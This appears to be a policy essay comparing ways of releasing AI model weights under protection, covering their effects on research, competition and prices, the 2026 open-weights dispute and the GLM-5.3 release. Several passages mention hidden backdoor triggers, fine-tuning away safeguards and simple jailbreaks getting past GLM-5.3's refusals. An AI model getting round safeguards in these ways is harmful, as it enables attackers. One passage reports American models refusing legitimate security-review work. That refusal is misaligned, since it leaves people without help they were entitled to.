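For research that needs only querying, a protected copy would be better than a hosted model. The file stays the same, so another group can repeat an experiment years later. The developer cannot suspend a researcher's account or see the test questions. These advantages disappear if the copy needs a new key every month. A release with encrypted weights never has all of them, because the developer must decrypt each answer.

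A TEE is the most adaptable of the locks that hide weights. If it ran a good enough research program, it could support nearly every task in the first table except those that need training data. But the developer would have to write or approve that program, and without it researchers could only send prompts. None of the products that run Gemini on customers' premises appears to include such a program.

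Obfuscation would be the worst option for auditors. A model might behave well until its input contains a secret phrase, and Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding such hidden triggers. If the obfuscation worked perfectly, nobody could find the trigger by inspecting the obfuscated file either. Users would have to trust the developer, or an auditor who had seen the original weights and could prove that the obfuscated file was made from them.

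If a lock hides a model's weights, outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's worst-case test on their own copies. Because the lock might fail, the developer should test the model as though its weights were already public, even though the lock is meant to stop the public from fine-tuning it. The developer should also let outside evaluators fine-tune the unlocked version before release.

Researchers could still do most of their work on weights trained to resist fine-tuning. They could study the model's activity, look for hidden triggers and test the defence itself, as outside researchers have done. The resistance would mainly hinder those with good reasons to fine-tune on the restricted subject, such as measuring how much danger remains.

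Under a restrictive licence, researchers can still use every technique, but some may breach the licence by doing so. Meta, for example, bans removing Llama 4's safety measures, and a ban like that would cover the first step OpenAI took in its own test of gpt-oss. A developer could fix this by adding an exception for safety research to the licence.

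## Competition, cost and user control

Most people who use open models want one that suits their work, costs little and keeps running, rather than one to research. NVIDIA, Microsoft and 23 other organisations argued in an open letter of 24 July 2026 that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. A locked release would preserve the benefits that depend only on running a model and remove those that depend on changing it.

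### What each benefit requires

Adapting a model to a trade or a language usually requires modifying it. A law firm can paste its documents into the prompt, but prompting won't teach a model to write good Welsh. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) separates the cost of adapting a model from the price of using it. In its mathematical model of the market, openness lowers the cost of adaptation, while the licence fee reduces what a business earns each time a customer uses its product. Businesses could therefore face a high cost of adapting a locked model even if the developer gave it away.

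Only some rival products require modifying the model. A company can build a tool for checking contracts on top of an unchanged model, but to sell a model that analyzes contracts better than the original, it has to change the weights or train its own.

Users can choose a host as long as someone other than the developer can run the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude under agreements with its developer, Anthropic. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that any firm with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it.

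Customers who want to keep their data private also need only to run the model locally, unless they want to train it on that data. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so many businesses will rent them from a host.

Users who want protection against a developer withdrawing a model need a copy they can run without anyone's permission. After a few years they may also need to be able to modify it, because someone has to fix its faults once the developer stops doing so.

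Prices are lower partly because hosts compete to run the same weights, which in principle requires no modification. Companies also train smaller models to do one job cheaply, which does require modification.

### Models and products built on open weights

Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family on Hugging Face, though such totals can include compressed copies and abandoned experiments. Far fewer models reach paying customers. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text generators in July 2025, but Demirer's group counted only 434 open models that had ever appeared by that December on OpenRouter, a marketplace where businesses rent access to models. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use has no reason to list it on a marketplace, so the OpenRouter count understates how many modified models are in use.

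Some companies have built commercial products this way. Perplexity, a search company that signed the July letter, made its Sonar search model in early 2025 by further training Meta's Llama 3.3. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 competed with coding models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Cursor did not have to pay for pre-training a large model of its own.

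Perplexity also published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. A lock that preserved all of R1's refusals would have prevented this.

The value of all this activity is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a GitHub report of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the site in 2024, up 98% in a year, but they acknowledge that few studies have measured the economic effect of advanced open-weight models. Many of those projects probably just send prompts to a model.

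### Prices when many hosts offer the same model

A company that hosts an open model pays for chips and electricity but not for training the model. *Observations about LLM inference pricing*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, compared hosts' prices around the start of 2025. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the cheapest host charged $0.90 per million tokens, the median about $3.50 and the most expensive $9.50. A customer using a billion tokens a month would have paid between $900 and $9,500, depending on the host. Five hosts offered another model, Mixtral-8x22B, at prices from $0.60 to $3.00 per million tokens.

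Such wide price gaps are odd for a product that is supposedly identical everywhere. The analysis suggests that some customers pay more for speed or reliability, or stay with a cloud company they already use. It also found that some hosts quantise the weights to save money. One sold a compressed version of DeepSeek-V3 for $0.25, less than any host charged for the full version. So even customers who only run a model can benefit from a host's freedom to change it.

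Competition among hosts grew quickly during 2025. OpenRouter's data covered 27 hosts in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and most of the new hosts served open models. The table gives the figures Demirer and colleagues collected from OpenRouter.

| Measure | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models ever listed, by December 2025 | 434 | 217 |
| Developers | 75 | 10 |
| Most hosts for one model | More than 20 | About five |
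| Chance of a price change in a week, weighted by use | 10.5% | 0.9% |
| Share of all tokens | Under 30% | Over 70% |

Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, and the 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, repeats that figure. Competition among hosts explains only part of the gap. Developers of closed models have to recover training costs through their prices, while hosts of open models don't. Benchmarks may also not measure some qualities customers care about, since most customers still chose the more expensive models. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers, so other businesses may choose differently.

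The saving also seems smaller among the most capable models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models offered the best value at low and mid-range prices, while closed models scored highest. *State of AI* (2026) found a similar pattern among OpenRouter's customers, who used open models for large volumes of cheap work and closed ones for more valuable tasks.

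Open models can lower prices even for people who never use them. In an economic model from the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, a closed developer responds to an open rival by cutting prices for its middling customers, who are the most tempted to leave, while customers who need the best model stay anyway.

Not every open model has competing hosts. In late 2025, 137 open models had only one host on OpenRouter, and 14 had ten or more. Low prices may not last, because someone has to pay to develop the next model. Hedlin reports that some developers of open models struggle to raise capital, and wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to those that meet standards for performance and safety.

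### What each release would preserve

The next table assumes that each protection works and leaves out speed, although encrypted inference and obfuscation are far too slow for commercial use with today's large models. Encrypted inference here means that users run encrypted weights and the developer decrypts each answer.

| Benefit | Trusted hardware | Encrypted inference | Obfuscation | Weights that resist fine-tuning | Restrictive licence |
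|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting the model | Within the developer's limits | No | No | Yes, outside restricted subjects | Usually |
| Building rival products | Mostly with the unchanged model | With the unchanged model | With the unchanged model | Yes, outside restricted subjects | Yes, unless the terms exclude the company or use |
| Choice of host | Among hosts with approved chips | Yes, but every answer needs the developer | Yes | Yes | If the terms allow commercial hosting |
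| Lower prices | Only if keys are cheap | Only if decryption is cheap | Yes | Yes | If hosts may compete |
| Private data | Yes, if the approved program keeps it private | Yes, if the user masks the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against withdrawal | Only if the copy never needs a new key | No | Yes | Yes | In practice, though the right to use it may end |

Trusted hardware is the only lock in the table that companies can already sell, as Google does with Gemini on customers' premises. But it would do little to lower prices. Some hosts of open models, such as Cerebras and Groq, compete on speed with chips they designed themselves, and a developer who approved only Intel and NVIDIA hardware would exclude them. Demirer's group found that about 14% of hosts ran a model more than five times as fast as its slowest host, so customers would notice the loss. The developer could also charge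 each host for keys, which would give it nearly as much control over prices as it has with a closed model.

### The industry dispute of 2026

The July letter appeared while American officials were considering how to respond to Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that rivalled leading American ones. Its signatories wanted the US government to avoid early restrictions on open models and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and that customers should not have to depend on one provider. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Google and OpenAI soon signed, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

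Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 start-ups, said that a ban on open models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use them (ChinaTechNews, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). He was talking about companies that use open models, including those that don't modify them.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he rejected the claim that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release.

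The two sides disagree about less than the public argument suggested. The letter's best examples come from computer security, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Both could be right, and if they are, it would be a mistake to apply the same rule to all dangerous abilities.

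Each side also has money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that NVIDIA benefits from any model that increases demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has. Microsoft rents out both open and closed models through its cloud business. OpenAI signed despite selling mostly closed models, so commercial interest doesn't predict every company's position.

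The Open Source Initiative, which has a smaller commercial stake, agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and keep the market competitive. It has supported calls for the United States to develop more open models, but it still wants developers to release more than the weights.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, has said that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported her view in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If nearly every business and public service comes to depend on a few models, the companies that control those models can decide who may use them, for what and at what price. A government that controls those companies gains the same power.

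Protected copies would do little about this. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes wider use of AI from wider participation in developing it, sharing its profits and governing it. A protected copy mainly spreads use, because the developer still decides how the model behaves and who may build on it. But this argument doesn't require every model to be open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) concludes that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, and proposes looking for other ways to get the same benefits. Anyone worried about concentration of power also has to consider that powerful models can help attackers gain power over everyone else.

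### GLM-5.3

In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model of 320 billion weights with strong hacking skills. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held the weights back for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model, then released them under the permissive MIT licence. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying a release.

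Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield" in a post quoted by Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also admitted that it could not control how people used or modified the weights once they were public.

Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026), reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. The assessment concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, and acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

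Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison of the two companies' safeguards deserves some caution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

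A lock would have preserved only these weak refusals. To keep attackers from using GLM-5.3's skills, Z.ai would also have needed stronger refusals or a way to monitor for misuse.

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with similar skills. The company gave approved defenders access first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Early access gave these defenders a head start, but Anthropic chose who received it. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program might not be approved, but could download GLM-5.3 without applying.

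### Dependence on whoever holds the keys

A company can quickly lose access to a model it doesn't control, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026. The export order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone arrived on 12 June, when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reported that about 100 computer-security leaders called on the government to reverse the order, saying it had taken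 the best models away from defenders.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to seek out and fix security risks, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

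The developer wanted to keep serving its customers but could not. A customer worried that a model will be withdrawn therefore has to consider both the developer and anyone who can give it orders. Buying through another cloud company would not have helped, because the order applied to the models wherever they ran. The Next Web reported that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the shutdown as evidence that people couldn't rely on American models.

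Switching is also harder for companies that have built their systems around one model. Demirer's group found that about half the firms on Microsoft's Azure used only one model in a typical month in mid-2025, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work.

A protected copy could soften such a shock, depending on how long its keys last. Suppose each copy needs a new key every month, and an order like the one in June forbids the developer to issue any. A company that renewed on 11 June could run the model until 11 July and might never notice the order, while one whose key expired on 15 June would lose the model for about two weeks. Yearly keys would have protected nearly everyone, but would also have let a criminal's copy run for up to a year after the developer discovered the crime.

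From a safety perspective, the reason to have keys is that they can be revoked. If Fable 5 had turned out to help people attack hospitals, Anthropic could have stopped it within hours, whereas Z.ai has no way to recall GLM-5.3. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. It objected to how this government did it, and asked for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

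That is a reasonable answer to the case for irrevocable copies, but it depends on rules that did not exist in June. Customers might accept keys more readily if a contract or law listed the grounds for withholding them, required notice except in emergencies and let an independent body review the decision. A developer could also divide control of the keys among organisations in several countries, so that no one government could cut everyone off. This would also slow justified withdrawals, and the delay could matter more than the protection if a model might help someone start a pandemic. There is little reason to require a key at all for a low-risk model, such as one that drafts invoices.

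### Running models and changing them

Supporters of protected copies can argue that most customers would not miss being able to modify a model. Demirer and colleagues report that businesses adopt AI by far most commonly by sending requests to a hosted model. A factory with a poor internet connection, for example, would gain more from having a capable locked model on site than from being allowed to retrain it.

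These customers still benefit from other people's modifications. Few of Cursor's users have ever fine-tuned a model, but they could choose Composer 2 because Cursor had fine-tuned one. Users who can't change a model depend on some other developer to offer a suitable version, which may not exist. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in to its systems, it used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions after American models had refused the work. A protected copy of one of those American models would have been no more useful than the hosted version.

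It is uncertain how much competition comes from people who modify models. The OpenRouter figures show strong price competition among hosts but don't separate modified models from originals. A protected copy could preserve much of that price competition if the developer issued keys to every qualified host on equal terms and let each set its own price. It would do much less for companies that want to improve on the model. Limited fine-tuning inside trusted hardware would help a business that works with an unusual dialect or type of document, but a developer has little reason to approve training that produces a direct rival.

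The value of a protected copy also depends on what the developer would have released otherwise. If the alternative was a hosted model, customers gain privacy and some independence, but if it was open weights, they lose the products that modification makes possible. One compromise is staged release, in which a developer starts with restricted access and opens the model up as evidence of its safety accumulates. Companies that modify models would have to wait, and they could lose customers during even a short wait because the leading model typically keeps its place for only a few months.
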